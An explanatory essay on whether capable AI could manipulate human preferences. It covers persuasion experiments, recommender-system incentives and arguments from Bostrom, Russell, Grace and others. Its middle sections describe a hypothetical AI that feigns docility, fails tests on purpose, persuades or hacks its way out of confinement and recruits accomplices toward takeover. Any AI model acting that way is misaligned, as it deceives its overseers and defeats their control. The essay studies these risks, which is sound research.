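# Can a capable optimiser manipulate or master human preferences, and does human diversity limit it?

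## What the dispute is about

Researchers who study AI risk disagree about whether a sufficiently capable AI system could change what people want, and do so reliably enough to control them. Philosophers and computer scientists first argued about hypothetical machines. They now also argue over evidence from experiments with chatbots and from research on recommender systems, the software that chooses which items each user of a platform sees.

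One side holds that an AI system with the wrong goal could change people to suit that goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a machine far more intelligent than any person could do this. The computer scientist Stuart Russell sees an early version in existing social-media algorithms, which he described in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) as learning to raise clicks "by manipulating human preferences". A system that scores points for a human response can earn them by serving people as they are or by changing them so that they give the response more readily.

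The other side holds that people are too varied for this to work. Adam Elkus, in The New Atlantis' *AI Can’t Beat Stupid* (2023), argued that other people's minds will always be "unpredictable, unknowable, and uncontrollable to some significant extent", even to a great intelligence. He points to powerful planners who failed because of other people. Vladimir Putin invaded Ukraine after relying on subordinates who told him what he wanted to hear, and American health authorities, with enormous resources, failed to get the public to wear masks. Elkus concedes that none of this decisively refutes the frightening scenarios, but he objects that human folly in them always helps the machine and never hinders it.

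### Optimisers and their objectives

An optimiser is a system that selects actions because they score well on some objective. The objective is the quantity its builders made or trained it to increase, such as clicks, sales, approving ratings or games of chess won. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* gives the example of the chess program Stockfish. A weaker player cannot foresee Stockfish's next move, since anyone who could would play as well as Stockfish, but can easily foresee that Stockfish will win. By the same reasoning, an observer might have no idea how a capable optimiser would influence people and still expect it to succeed. But chess has fixed rules and a fully visible board, and much of the dispute is over how closely influencing people resembles playing chess.

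An optimiser is misaligned when its objective differs from what the people it affects want, whether or not it is malicious. Russell blames what he calls the "standard model" of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective, because nobody can completely and correctly specify what people care about. For example, an objective that counts clicks leaves out whether readers were later glad they had clicked.

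A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive domains. Kevin Kelly, founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, objects that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably beat people at remembering strings of digits, yet survive only because people allow them to. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses a more extreme definition, a system with arbitrarily great cognitive ability, memory and computing power, bound only by the laws of physics. This definition is useful because any limit on such a system also applies to every weaker one.

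### Belief, attitude, choice and preference

Suppose Tom eats beef most evenings. He may believe that beef is bad for his heart, which is a factual belief that could be wrong. His attitude to a tax on red meat is how far he says he agrees with it, and most persuasion experiments measure something like this. If he orders lentils on Tuesday, that is a choice. His preference is which he wants more, a life with beef or a life without it, whatever he orders that day.

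The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a person ranks one thing above another. Economists have often tried to infer such rankings from people's choices, but this can mislead. In the encyclopedia's example, a dinner guest named Erna politely declines an apple because it is the last piece of fruit in the basket. She would have taken the apple if there had also been an orange, even though she need not like apples any more in that case. The philosopher Daniel Hausman defines a preference more strictly, as a judgement that one thing is better than another all things considered. *What Preferences Really Are* (2018) rejects his account and doubts that economics needs an explicit definition. The encyclopedia's looser definition is enough for questions about manipulation.

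A preference can change because a belief changed or because a value did, and a model that Richard Jeffrey published in 1977 makes the difference exact. Each possible world *w* has a value *u(w)* for the person. The value of a prospect X, written U(X), is the average of *u* over the worlds in which X is true, weighted by their probability. When the person comes to accept some proposition A, the value of X becomes

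U_A(X) = U(A ∩ X)

which is the average over the worlds in which both A and X are true. The underlying values *u* stay where they were. Suppose that a beef dinner is worth 10 to Tom if it does his heart no harm and 0 if it does, and that lentils are worth 6. While he puts the chance of harm at 10%, beef is worth 9 and he prefers it. Then he learns that he has a heart condition, which raises the chance to 50%. Beef falls to 5 and he prefers lentils, though he cares about taste and health exactly as before. It would be a different matter if he stopped enjoying beef, or began to care about cattle. Then *u* itself would have changed.

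The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that much apparent preference change, including addiction, fashion and the effects of marketing, reflects new information acting on stable preferences. If they were right about marketing, an optimiser could change much of what Tom does by changing only his beliefs. Either way, showing that AI changes what people want takes more than evidence that they revised an opinion after hearing some facts.

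People can also choose something without valuing it much, and an experiment can measure the two separately. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 people picked an e-book from a catalogue where one title in five was secretly "sponsored". Of those who talked to a chatbot instructed to push the sponsored titles, 61.2% picked one, compared with 22.4% of those who used a search page that merely ranked these titles near the top. Chance alone would give 20%. The researchers then offered everyone a dollar in place of the book. Roughly a third kept the book, with no reliable difference between groups. Salvi and colleagues read this as a sign that the chatbot had produced real conviction. But most people in every group preferred the dollar, so the chatbot may only have been steering a choice that few of them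 cared much about.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Showing Tom accurate figures on heart disease is legitimate persuasion, because it gives him a reason. Manipulation is harder to define. An influential account by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) defines it as hidden influence, meaning influence that people are not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of. The main difficulty, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains, is that people call nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure manipulation even though they are not hidden. A teenager who nags for a new phone, for example, is open about both the aim and the method.

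Some AI researchers still treat secrecy as central to manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from that user. The book-buying chatbot fits this definition fairly well, since only 22.3% of the people it worked on reported noticing any bias. But when Salvi and colleagues added a warning and a visible "Sponsored" label, 55.5% still picked a sponsored book, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Under the hidden-influence definition, much the same steering might no longer count as manipulation once it was labelled. It is safer to define manipulation as influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement, often covertly. This definition also has unclear cases, such as graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, which work partly through emotion but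 are far from obviously manipulative.

Software raises a further problem about intent, because an algorithm that tests many page designs and keeps whichever sells most may exploit a weakness that no person set out to exploit. Philosophers have not settled whether this is manipulation. Michael Klenk proposes treating manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which the influencer disregards whether the method reveals any reasons to the person being influenced. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) separates incentives, intent, covertness and harm, so a researcher can look for an influence incentive (a situation in which changing people raises an optimiser's score) without first deciding whether the optimiser intends anything. A system often has much to gain from changing people if it can influence them easily, but little if its outputs barely affect them.

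### Three grades of success

An optimiser might influence people's preferences at three grades, and evidence for one grade is not evidence for the next. It might shift the average of a population, so that a country eats somewhat less beef. It might steer a chosen individual, so that Tom orders lentils. Or it might achieve mastery, the power to reliably and durably set what most people want.

An average effect can't be used to predict how a particular person will respond. Suppose a campaign raises average agreement with a meat tax by 5 points out of 100. The average is the same whether everyone moved up 5 points, one person in ten moved up 50 and nobody else moved, or half the population went up 20 and the other half went down 10. This matters little to a party that needs a million votes from anyone, but it matters to a blackmailer who needs one particular engineer. Even the book-buying chatbot,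 which dealt with people one at a time, failed to get nearly four in ten to choose a sponsored book, although it could steer them to any title in a fifth of the catalogue rather than to a single one.

Mastering people's preferences also requires lasting effects, and it means changing what people want, not just their opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a political conversation with GPT-4o on participants' opinions remained one month later. That is enough to matter in an election, but it is far less than the reprogramming of all or most of a person's mental states. Writers on free will call this global manipulation, and it is the nearest philosophical equivalent to mastery.

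Both sides have to account for the gap between the grades. Someone who cites a successful persuasion experiment as a step towards mastery still has to explain the remaining steps. A critic who shows that mastery is impossible has not shown that AI influence is safe, because a catastrophe might require far less than mastery. Elkus's own essay opens with a villain's plot in which "Not all targets succumb, but enough do the villain's bidding".

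### Three kinds of human variability

"People are too varied to control" can mean several things, and Elkus's essay in The New Atlantis moves between them quickly. His observation that people do not all share the same interests is about heterogeneity, or differences between people. For example, a leaflet on heart disease moves Tom but not his neighbour, while a photograph of a calf moves the neighbour but not Tom. Such differences defeat anyone who must send everybody the same message, but they are much less of an obstacle to a system that can tell the two men apart, provided that each responds consistently.

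A person's behaviour is unpredictable to the extent that nobody can forecast it from the information available. Tom orders beef on some Tuesdays and lentils on others, and nothing in his records or his neighbour's shows which it will be. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) traces some of this unpredictability to chaotic dynamics in the brain, in which tiny disturbances grow until they alter the outcome, and concludes that complete prediction or control of a brain is impossible. It also allows that people might be controllable even where they are unpredictable, if a controller can correct their course before the divergence grows too large. For example, a waiter who sees Tom hesitate might sway him by recommending the lentils, without having forecast his order that morning.

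Adaptation is change in response to the attempt at influence. For example, Tom might notice that his diet app is designed to influence him and delete it, or a regulator might ban the technique. Elkus recalls the Uber and Lyft drivers who gamed the software that managed them by colluding to cause surge prices. Adaptation makes the optimiser's data go out of date, however much data it has. Salvi and colleagues recorded a small instance of this. After they revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced active persuasion.

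The arguments from different kinds of human variability are independent, so one can fail even if the others are sound. For example, if the same message worked about equally well on nearly everyone, differences between people would matter less than critics suppose, but people might still learn to resist the message.

### How researchers measure persuasion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran a typical experiment. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then assigned them at random to a text conversation with a human or AI persuader, or to a control group, whose members chatted with an AI model about a neutral topic. Afterwards everyone rated the proposal again. The treatment effect is the difference between the groups:

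effect = average final rating (treatment) − average final rating (control)

The control group accounts for changes in ratings between the first and second time people are asked that have nothing to do with persuasion. Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in everything except the conversation. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, had an effect of 8.3 points. The AI systems' effect was 4.6 points larger, at about 13 points.

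An effect of thirteen points on an agreement scale is a shift in average agreement, and does not mean that thirteen people in a hundred changed sides. Percentage points give a number of people per hundred only when the outcome is something each person either does or does not do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that a conversation with an AI model raised the share of people who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points, or about twenty extra signatures for every hundred people. Support for the petitions rose by 0.15 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average, and dividing an effect by it lets researchers compare results from different scales. If answers on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25 points, an effect of 0.15 would be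 just under 4 points.

Across the eight persuasive strategies in that experiment, the correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was only 0.18, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Eight strategies are too few to rule out a moderate link, but in an earlier round with fifteen conditions the correlation was 0.05. Supplying facts about the issue was also among the best strategies for changing attitudes, yet it produced the fewest signatures. A shift in Tom's stated view of a meat tax is therefore poor evidence about what he will sign, and even weaker evidence about what he will eat.

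Relative percentages also need careful reading. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling a model to rely on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive. The effect on the agreement scale rose from 8.3 points to 10.6.

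## Bostrom's case that a superintelligence could manipulate people

Experiments with chatbots measure how far existing systems change opinions and choices. Bostrom starts from a machine far more capable than any that existed when he wrote, and infers what it would do from what would serve its goals. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, spreads the reasoning over several chapters and aims it at a larger conclusion, that such a machine could easily cause human extinction. The part about manipulating people comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

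1. A system's intelligence does not determine its final goals, so a superintelligence could have goals that conflict with what people want.
2. Whatever its final goal, such a system would usually do better by gaining resources and by preventing people from interfering with it.
3. While people could still stop it, it would do better by appearing cooperative.
4. A superintelligence would be far better than people at understanding and persuading people.
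5. So a superintelligence with a conflicting goal would have both a reason to manipulate people and the ability to do it.

### Goals, resources and good behaviour

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and goals are independent. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which he argues could serve almost any final goal, even counting the grains of sand on a beach. His earlier paper, *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than a mild headache on Wednesday. This may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning. The thesis concerns only what is possible, but Bostrom also suggests that odd goals are likely, because calculating digits of pi is far easier to program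 than anything resembling human values, and developers in a hurry might settle for a goal of that kind.

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that a few intermediate aims help with nearly every final goal. A machine built to count grains of sand will count none if somebody switches it off, and fewer if engineers give it a different goal. It will count faster with more computers. Survival, an unchanged goal, better technology and more resources are therefore useful to it. People are relevant because they can supply these things or take them away.

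An AI system could have a reason to take over the world without that reason being strong enough to act on. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), writes that control of the universe would help her find romance, but that seeking it would take an absurd amount of effort. Whether a takeover would be worth the effort to an AI system depends on quantities that the thesis does not specify. Grace also doubts that useful AI systems must search for every possible means to their goals. A system could behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable who never considers nanotechnology that alters brains. These are good objections to the idea that nearly any goal leads to world conquest. They are less reassuring about small manipulations, since misleading one supervisor takes far less effort than conquering the world.

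Bostrom argues that good behaviour in a closed test environment would not show that a system is safe to release. Friendly and unfriendly systems would both behave well there, because both could better achieve their goals once released. An unfriendly system might also fail some tests on purpose to hide how capable it had become. Once nobody could stop it, it would no longer cooperate, a change Bostrom calls the treacherous turn.

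If this happened, the testers would be among the first people the machine manipulated, and it would not need to change their preferences. They would still want a safe machine and wrongly believe they had one. The argument also makes the matter hard to settle by experiment. If safe and treacherous systems would both behave well during testing, good behaviour is not evidence of either safety or treachery.

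### Social manipulation as a superpower

Bostrom lists six strategically important tasks and calls excellence at any of them a superpower. The tasks are strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research, economic productivity and amplifying one's own intelligence. Social manipulation includes both modelling people's psychology and persuading them. A system might use it to recruit supporters, talk its guards into releasing it, or persuade a state to adopt a policy.

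A superpower is relative to what others can do. For technology research, economic productivity and intelligence amplification, Bostrom requires a system to substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. *Superintelligence 8*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, applies this standard to all six superpowers. But the book compares skill at social manipulation with the skills of other agents, such as the system's rivals and the people it is trying to influence. A machine would therefore have to out-argue only the people it dealt with and anyone competing for their attention, not all of humanity combined. If those people had capable AI advisers of their own, the same persuasive skill might no longer amount to a superpower.

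Bostrom argues that a superintelligence could acquire whatever social skills it lacked to manipulate people, even if it started out socially clumsy, provided it was good enough at improving itself. He thinks the picture of a brilliant but socially clumsy machine comes from observing today's computers and the people who like working with them. He suggests that a superintelligence might exceed us in intelligence by as much as an ordinary person exceeds a beetle or a worm.

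The comparison conveys a large gap, but it does not show that persuasion can be improved without limit. People are far more capable than beetles, yet still control them mostly with traps and poison. Grace calls this the question of headroom. Nobody can play noughts and crosses much better than a competent adult, and she considers it possible that human behaviour is "not readily predictable or manipulable very far beyond what we have explored". She guesses that there is a lot of headroom in the domains that matter, but does not think this is obvious. Measurements of AI persuasion are more direct evidence than analogies with insects.

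### Where the takeover scenario needs people

Bostrom illustrates the argument with a scenario in four phases. In the first, scientists build a "seed AI", a system that can improve its own intelligence but still depends on programmers for most of the work. The programmers are already inclined to continue. The second phase begins when the system becomes better at AI design than they are. It then improves itself in rapid cycles and acquires all six superpowers. It doesn't need to persuade anyone during this phase, as long as nobody interrupts it.

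The system influences people almost entirely in the third phase, covert preparation. It may conceal its growing ability and pretend to be docile. If its developers have confined it to an isolated computer, it may persuade them to connect it to the internet, or it may hack its way out. It can make money, legally or illegally. To act in the physical world, it can take over robots and automated laboratories, buy services, or persuade people to act for it.

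In the fourth phase, the system no longer needs secrecy, and what people want no longer affects the outcome. It might kill everyone with a weapon it had prepared in advance, or cover the planet with its own construction projects until people could no longer live there.

In a more concrete version, which Bostrom takes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the system might need very little human help. It designs proteins that assemble themselves into a primitive machine. It emails the DNA sequences to laboratories that make DNA to order, then finds at least one person whom it can pay, blackmail or fool into mixing the contents of the vials they send. The primitive machine builds better ones, which build better ones still. Bostrom points out that strangers on the internet already talk gullible people into following simple instructions every day. He concludes that "a single pair of helping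 human hands" would probably be enough to complete the covert phase.

### Why a few people might be enough

*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, an outline for a university seminar, credits a superintelligence with the means to bring everything on Earth, "including humans", under its control. For the dispute over human diversity, the most important feature of the scenario is that it does not need that much influence at the start. It needs a few people in useful positions, and sometimes anyone willing is enough. Finding someone willing takes even less influence than steering a chosen individual, and far less than mastery.

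The differences between people that critics point to can help a system recruit someone. Suppose that only one person in a thousand would agree to mix the vials. A system that approached 5,000 people, each deciding independently, would have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one who agreed. If everyone were equally and firmly resistant, it would find nobody.

But the scenario also requires secrecy, and every approach risks exposure. Let *p* be the chance that a person agrees and *q* the chance that the person raises an effective alarm instead. If the system keeps approaching people until one of these things happens, the chance that it finds an accomplice first is

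p / (p + q)

With *p* at one in a thousand and *q* at one in a hundred, that comes to only 9%, however many people the system contacts. It rises to 67% if the system can pick out people who are twenty times as likely to agree, with *q* unchanged. The case for a few accomplices therefore depends on how well the system can choose them and on whether anyone listens to those who raise an alarm.

How much one accomplice can do also depends on institutions. If a laboratory needs three officials to approve a shipment, and each has an independent one-in-five chance of giving in, all three will give in less than 1% of the time. That figure would be much higher if one forged document could fool them all, so separate approvals help when the officials check different things.

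Persuasion is also only one of several ways a powerful system might escape its restrictions. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) set out an argument in which any of four would be enough: acting through people and organisations, making copies of itself or using tools, hacking or dismantling whatever restrains it, or doing something its designers did not foresee. They take no position on whether the argument is correct. Under this argument, even if people were impossible to manipulate, the other three routes would remain open.

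Money is another alternative, and it works unusually well on people with different preferences. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses "power" for the sort of thing that helps many different agents pursue many different objectives, and gives money as an example. Because money is useful for so many objectives, people who want quite different things will work for it. A courier need not be gullible to carry a parcel for a normal fee, and the system need not find out what the courier cares about.

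Bostrom's argument therefore avoids the simplest form of the objection, that people are too varied for one machine to control them all. But one person's help is enough only if the technology does everything else, as in Yudkowsky's version, where a vial of proteins grows into an industrial base. Without some such shortcut, a system would need a great many people to run power stations, mines and chip factories for years before it could do without them. The Manhattan Project, as Grace notes, took about a hundred thousand people several years. With that many people over that much time, disagreement, error and organisational friction would matter again. The number of people a machine must influence depends largely on how much it can do without their help.

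Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom suggests that a project with an enormous technological lead might get other countries to disarm by using a superbly designed propaganda campaign to persuade most of their citizens of the virtues of global unity. Human diversity is a much more serious obstacle there, because the campaign would have to persuade majorities in several countries at once while their governments watched. Bostrom offers the campaign as one possibility, and the takeover scenario does not rely on it.

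### When changing people is the goal itself

In the takeover scenario, people are obstacles or helpers, and the machine influences them to get something else. Bostrom also considers objectives that refer to people directly. He uses the term "perverse instantiation" for cases where a system fulfils its objective in a way its designers never intended. *Superintelligence 12*, from the same reading group, summarises one of his examples, in which someone asks an AI to make people smile and it acts on their facial muscles instead of giving them anything to smile about.

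Forbidding that trick does not solve the problem. An article published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) walks through the fixes Bostrom considers. If the designers forbid the AI to interfere with facial muscles, it can stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask for happiness instead of smiles, it can implant electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres.

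*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book, gives a longer version that links this failure to the treacherous turn. An AI's final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers, being charming and making money, and the sponsor grows more pleased as the AI improves. Then it becomes capable enough to see that electrodes would work better. It might well understand that the sponsor would hate the idea, but this makes no difference because its goal is to make the sponsor happy, not to do what the sponsor would have chosen. If it is not yet strong enough to carry out the plan, it has a reason to keep the plan secret.

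Human diversity offers little protection against manipulation by electrodes. Bostrom remarks in another context that the brains of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill would look nearly identical, with the same types of neuron in the same arrangement. A device that acts on this shared anatomy would not need to be tailored to either person's tastes. But Bostrom grants in a footnote to the 2012 paper that differences which look small can be functionally profound. Similar brains are no reason to expect similar responses to an argument or an advertisement.

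The electrode case also assumes that the machine already has physical power over its victim, so it gives no evidence that a machine could gain that power by persuasion. And it assumes that somebody wrote the machine's objective down in a few words, a picture Grace thinks is outdated. She compares leaving something essential out of a list of human values to a child leaving the nose out of a drawing, and argues that a system that learns from many examples of faces hardly ever forgets the nose. On this view, a system trained on plenty of human judgements would be unlikely to confuse happiness with electrodes. Grace allows for an exception, in which training accidentally produces a system that understands what its trainers want and only pretends to want it too. In that case, better examples would not help.

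### Benthall's objection: prediction needs data

The scenario depends on a machine that becomes vastly more capable by rewriting itself. Sebastian Benthall, in *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2015), argues that this would do little for its ability to predict, and that social manipulation is partly a matter of predicting people. He begins with Bostrom's own model of growth, in which the rate of increase of intelligence *I* is

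dI/dt = O / R

where *O* is the effort that goes into improvement and *R*, which Bostrom calls recalcitrance, is how strongly the system resists being improved. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence while *R* stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. But *R* may rise as well, since a system is likely to find the easy improvements first. If both rise linearly with intelligence, the growth rate levels off at a constant and there is no explosion.

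Benthall then asks what could improve a prediction, using Bayes' rule:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

Here *H* might be the hypothesis that a certain guard will take a bribe, and *D* everything the system has observed about that guard. The system can calculate the rule more accurately, until the calculation is exact, and faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It cannot intelligently improve P(H), its expectation before seeing any data, because it has no data to base the improvement on. Any other improvement requires better data, which has to come from the world. The system could not learn whether the guard was in debt by rewriting its own code.

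Thinking alone cannot reveal the guard's debts, but Benthall's limits are weaker than they look. No system can exceed a perfect calculation, but existing systems may fall far short of one, leaving a great deal to gain before they reach that limit. Better algorithms can also extract more from the data a system already has. And a system can apply what it has learned from records of millions of other people to the guard, even if it has never encountered him. Benthall's formula allows for such learning by counting it as data, but the system may then need few new observations.

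Benthall's argument also covers only self-modification. It does not apply to developers who buy more hardware and collect more data, or to a system that learns about people by talking to them. Benthall himself says that the argument is not decisive, and recommends that people worried about AI focus on who can obtain and store data. If he is right, the limits he describes would mainly slow the rise to superintelligence. Speed still matters to Bostrom's case because he expects a single project to gain a decisive lead only if the rise is fast or moderately fast. A slower rise would leave rivals with comparable systems and give the intended targets of manipulation time to acquire defences.

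### From intelligence to power

Fodor (2018), in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, accuses Bostrom of changing the meaning of "intelligence" partway through his argument. The orthogonality thesis is plausible if intelligence means only prediction and planning. But skill at planning does not guarantee skill at conversation or manipulation, so the superpowers Bostrom describes require a broader meaning of intelligence that covers nearly everything human minds can do. That includes pondering moral dilemmas and examining one's own goals, and Fodor finds it extraordinarily unlikely that a mind proficient at all this would continue to want only paperclips.

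Fodor is right that skill at planning does not automatically bring social skill, and Bostrom's answer that a machine could teach itself relies heavily on self-improvement. Fodor's claim about goals is less convincing. A confidence trickster has to understand what the victim values but doesn't have to share those values. A commenter on the essay replied that people with a deep grasp of literature, a talent for moral philosophy and great social skills have still wanted terrible things.

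Grace also doubts whether intelligence brings power at all. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day for a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the world. Bob's advantage comes from knowledge that other people accumulated and from a society that lets him use it. A clever machine would likewise depend on what society allowed it to do, and people might not let it own property or hold office. In a passage from *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014) that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, the computer scientist Ernest Davis similarly asks whether a superintelligence might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse, with a much larger brain but no corresponding gain in power.

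*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* replies that even a modest advantage in persuasion might be enough to gain power, given enough access. The companies behind the most popular chatbots can already reach almost a billion people through them, and their models write code that runs nearly everywhere. No Stone Age genius had comparable access. This access belongs first to the companies, so the argument applies at least as much to their owners as to a misaligned system, which would have to use it for its own purposes without the company noticing.

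Grace herself treats persuasion as the hardest route to close. In one of the futures she sketches, AI systems have no property, no votes and little trust, but they are very persuasive and nobody can stop them from communicating. People are constantly at risk of willingly handing them power, moved by claims that the AI systems are an oppressed minority. The main thing holding the systems back is that most people understand what they are after.

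## Russell's case that optimising for human responses changes people

Bostrom's argument is about a machine far more capable than any person. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) makes a related argument about social-media algorithms, which he accuses of manipulating their users. He does not consider these algorithms particularly intelligent, but they directly influence billions of people.

### The click-through argument

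Companies typically design these algorithms to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item the algorithm shows. Russell thinks that changing users' preferences to make users more predictable achieves this better than showing them what they already like, because a feed can then supply items they are likely to click on. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so pushing users towards the extremes would increase click-through.

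A feed can get more clicks from someone whose clicks are easier to predict. Suppose that Ana clicks on half of the items she sees about each of ten subjects, while Ben clicks on 90% of items about one subject and 5% of items about the other nine. If the feed chose subjects at random, Ana would click on 50% of items and Ben on only 13.5%. But once the feed has identified Ben's favourite subject, it can show him only that and get a click 90% of the time, while it can never do better than 50% with Ana. It would get more clicks by turning Ana into someone like Ben, although Ben enjoys much less of what there is to read.

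The gain would be the same whichever subject took over Ana's attention. The feed could make her a football fanatic and her neighbour a conspiracy theorist, and the two would not need to resemble each other.

Nobody has to intend any of this. If users who saw angrier posts in January clicked more in March, and the training gives the January posts credit for the March clicks, the algorithm will come to favour angry posts, even if nothing in it represents anger, politics or persuasion.

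The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubts that a program clever enough to subvert human society to achieve goals people gave it could fail to understand the problems it was causing them. Russell replies, much as Bostrom does in the electrode case, that a machine could understand those problems and still disregard them. Brooks's objection also doesn't apply to a simple click-counting algorithm, which can cause harm without understanding anything.

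Russell goes much further, blaming the algorithms for the resurgence of fascism and potentially for the end of the European Union and NATO. His argument does not support such strong claims, because it shows that changing people could raise an algorithm's score, but not that any company's algorithm has learned to do so. Changing someone's tastes is slow and the results are noisy, so a feed might gain far more by getting better at matching the tastes its users already have. A user who clicks more after discovering a new channel may only have learned that it exists. Whether real systems learn to change people is an empirical question, which researchers have studied in simulations, chatbots and social-media feeds.

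### What an objective leaves out

The click-through case is an example of a more general problem, which Russell (2014) described mathematically in *Of myths and moonshine*. He claims that a system that can affect *n* variables, but whose objective depends on only *k* of them, will "often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may get a terrible result from a system that did exactly what they asked. Russell compares this to the story of King Midas.

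This happens because the variables affect one another. Suppose that a feed can choose how angry its posts are, on a scale *a* from 0 to 10, and that

clicks = 50 + 4a

harm to users = a² / 2

with harm measured in the number of clicks that would make up for it. Someone who counted both would choose an anger level of 4, where the total is 50 + 16 − 8 = 58. A system that counts only clicks chooses 10, the highest level available. The extra anger brings in 40 clicks and does harm worth 50, so everyone would have been better off with no anger at all.

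Russell qualifies his claim with "often". *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* points out that the claim is not obviously true. It is likely to hold when a system pushes some quantity to values that would not occur naturally, but it may not hold if the quantity only has to reach a plausible value. A feed with a modest target for clicks might meet it with ordinary posts. And if anger had no effect on clicks, the feed would have no reason to increase anger. Users' preferences do affect clicks, so they are the kind of omitted variable that Russell should worry about. But a feed with a reason to push those preferences to an extreme may not be able to do so.

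### Why the time horizon matters

Suppose that a feed shows a user one item per session, and that the user clicks on 60% of items. The feed could instead show something the user does not yet like, such as partisan commentary. For ten sessions the user clicks on only 40% of it, but by then has acquired a taste for it and clicks on 90% from then on. The feed loses 0.2 clicks per session for ten sessions, or 2 clicks in total, and then gains 0.3 clicks per session. It recovers the loss within seven more sessions, so it is ahead from the 17th session.

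| Sessions counted | Expected clicks from serving existing tastes | Expected clicks from pushing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 16 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| 17 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| 100 | 60.0 | 85.0 |

An optimiser's horizon is how far ahead it counts results. If it counts only the next click, it never pushes, because pushing lowers the chance of that click from 0.6 to 0.4. If it counts a hundred sessions, pushing gains it 25 more clicks. The longer horizon therefore creates an influence incentive, even though the objective and the user are the same.

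The numbers are invented, but varying them shows what the argument depends on. The change in the user can be temporary. If it lasts at least seven sessions, the push still gains more clicks than it loses, because the feed can repeat it once it wears off. The push can also fail on most users. Each attempt loses 2 clicks and each success adds 27 over a hundred sessions, so the push gains clicks on average if it works on more than about 7% of users and the rest go back to clicking as before.

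In this example, people's willingness to leave protects them much better than their differences do. Each user who quits after the tenth session takes away 54 future clicks, which cancels the feed's gains from two successes.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that keeping the horizon short only partly prevents all this. A short horizon rules out any influence that takes longer than the horizon to carry out, and it removes the incentive for slow influence. But it also leaves out delayed harms. Clickbait gets a click now and makes users trust the recommendations less later, so an optimiser that counts only the next click will keep choosing it, while one with a longer horizon may not. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

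A short-sighted system can also change people without gaining anything from the change. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) warns that such systems can cause systematic and unwanted shifts in people's preferences. For example, a feed that shows football because the user clicks on it may deepen the user's interest in football, even if the system has no incentive to influence the user.

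### Scoring a person who changes

Clicks are a poor measure of what people want, so a better-designed system would try to satisfy their preferences. But if those preferences change, somebody has to decide which ones count. Carroll and colleagues, who include Russell, give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant is designed to maximise her eventual satisfaction, its best strategy may be to soothe her worries about her health until she eats badly without guilt. She would then be truly satisfied, although her earlier self would have been horrified.

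Their model extends a standard one in AI, the Markov decision process, in which a system observes the state of the world *s*, takes an action *a*, and receives a score from a reward function *R* as the world moves to its next state. They add a second quantity, θ, for the person's cognitive state. The system's actions can change θ as well as *s*, and a person with a different θ may score the same action differently. The total over *H* steps is

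score = Σ R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

and the difficulty is which θ to put in. It could be the person's initial state, the current state at each step, or the final one. Because θ covers beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, a change in θ might be no more than Tom learning about his heart condition.

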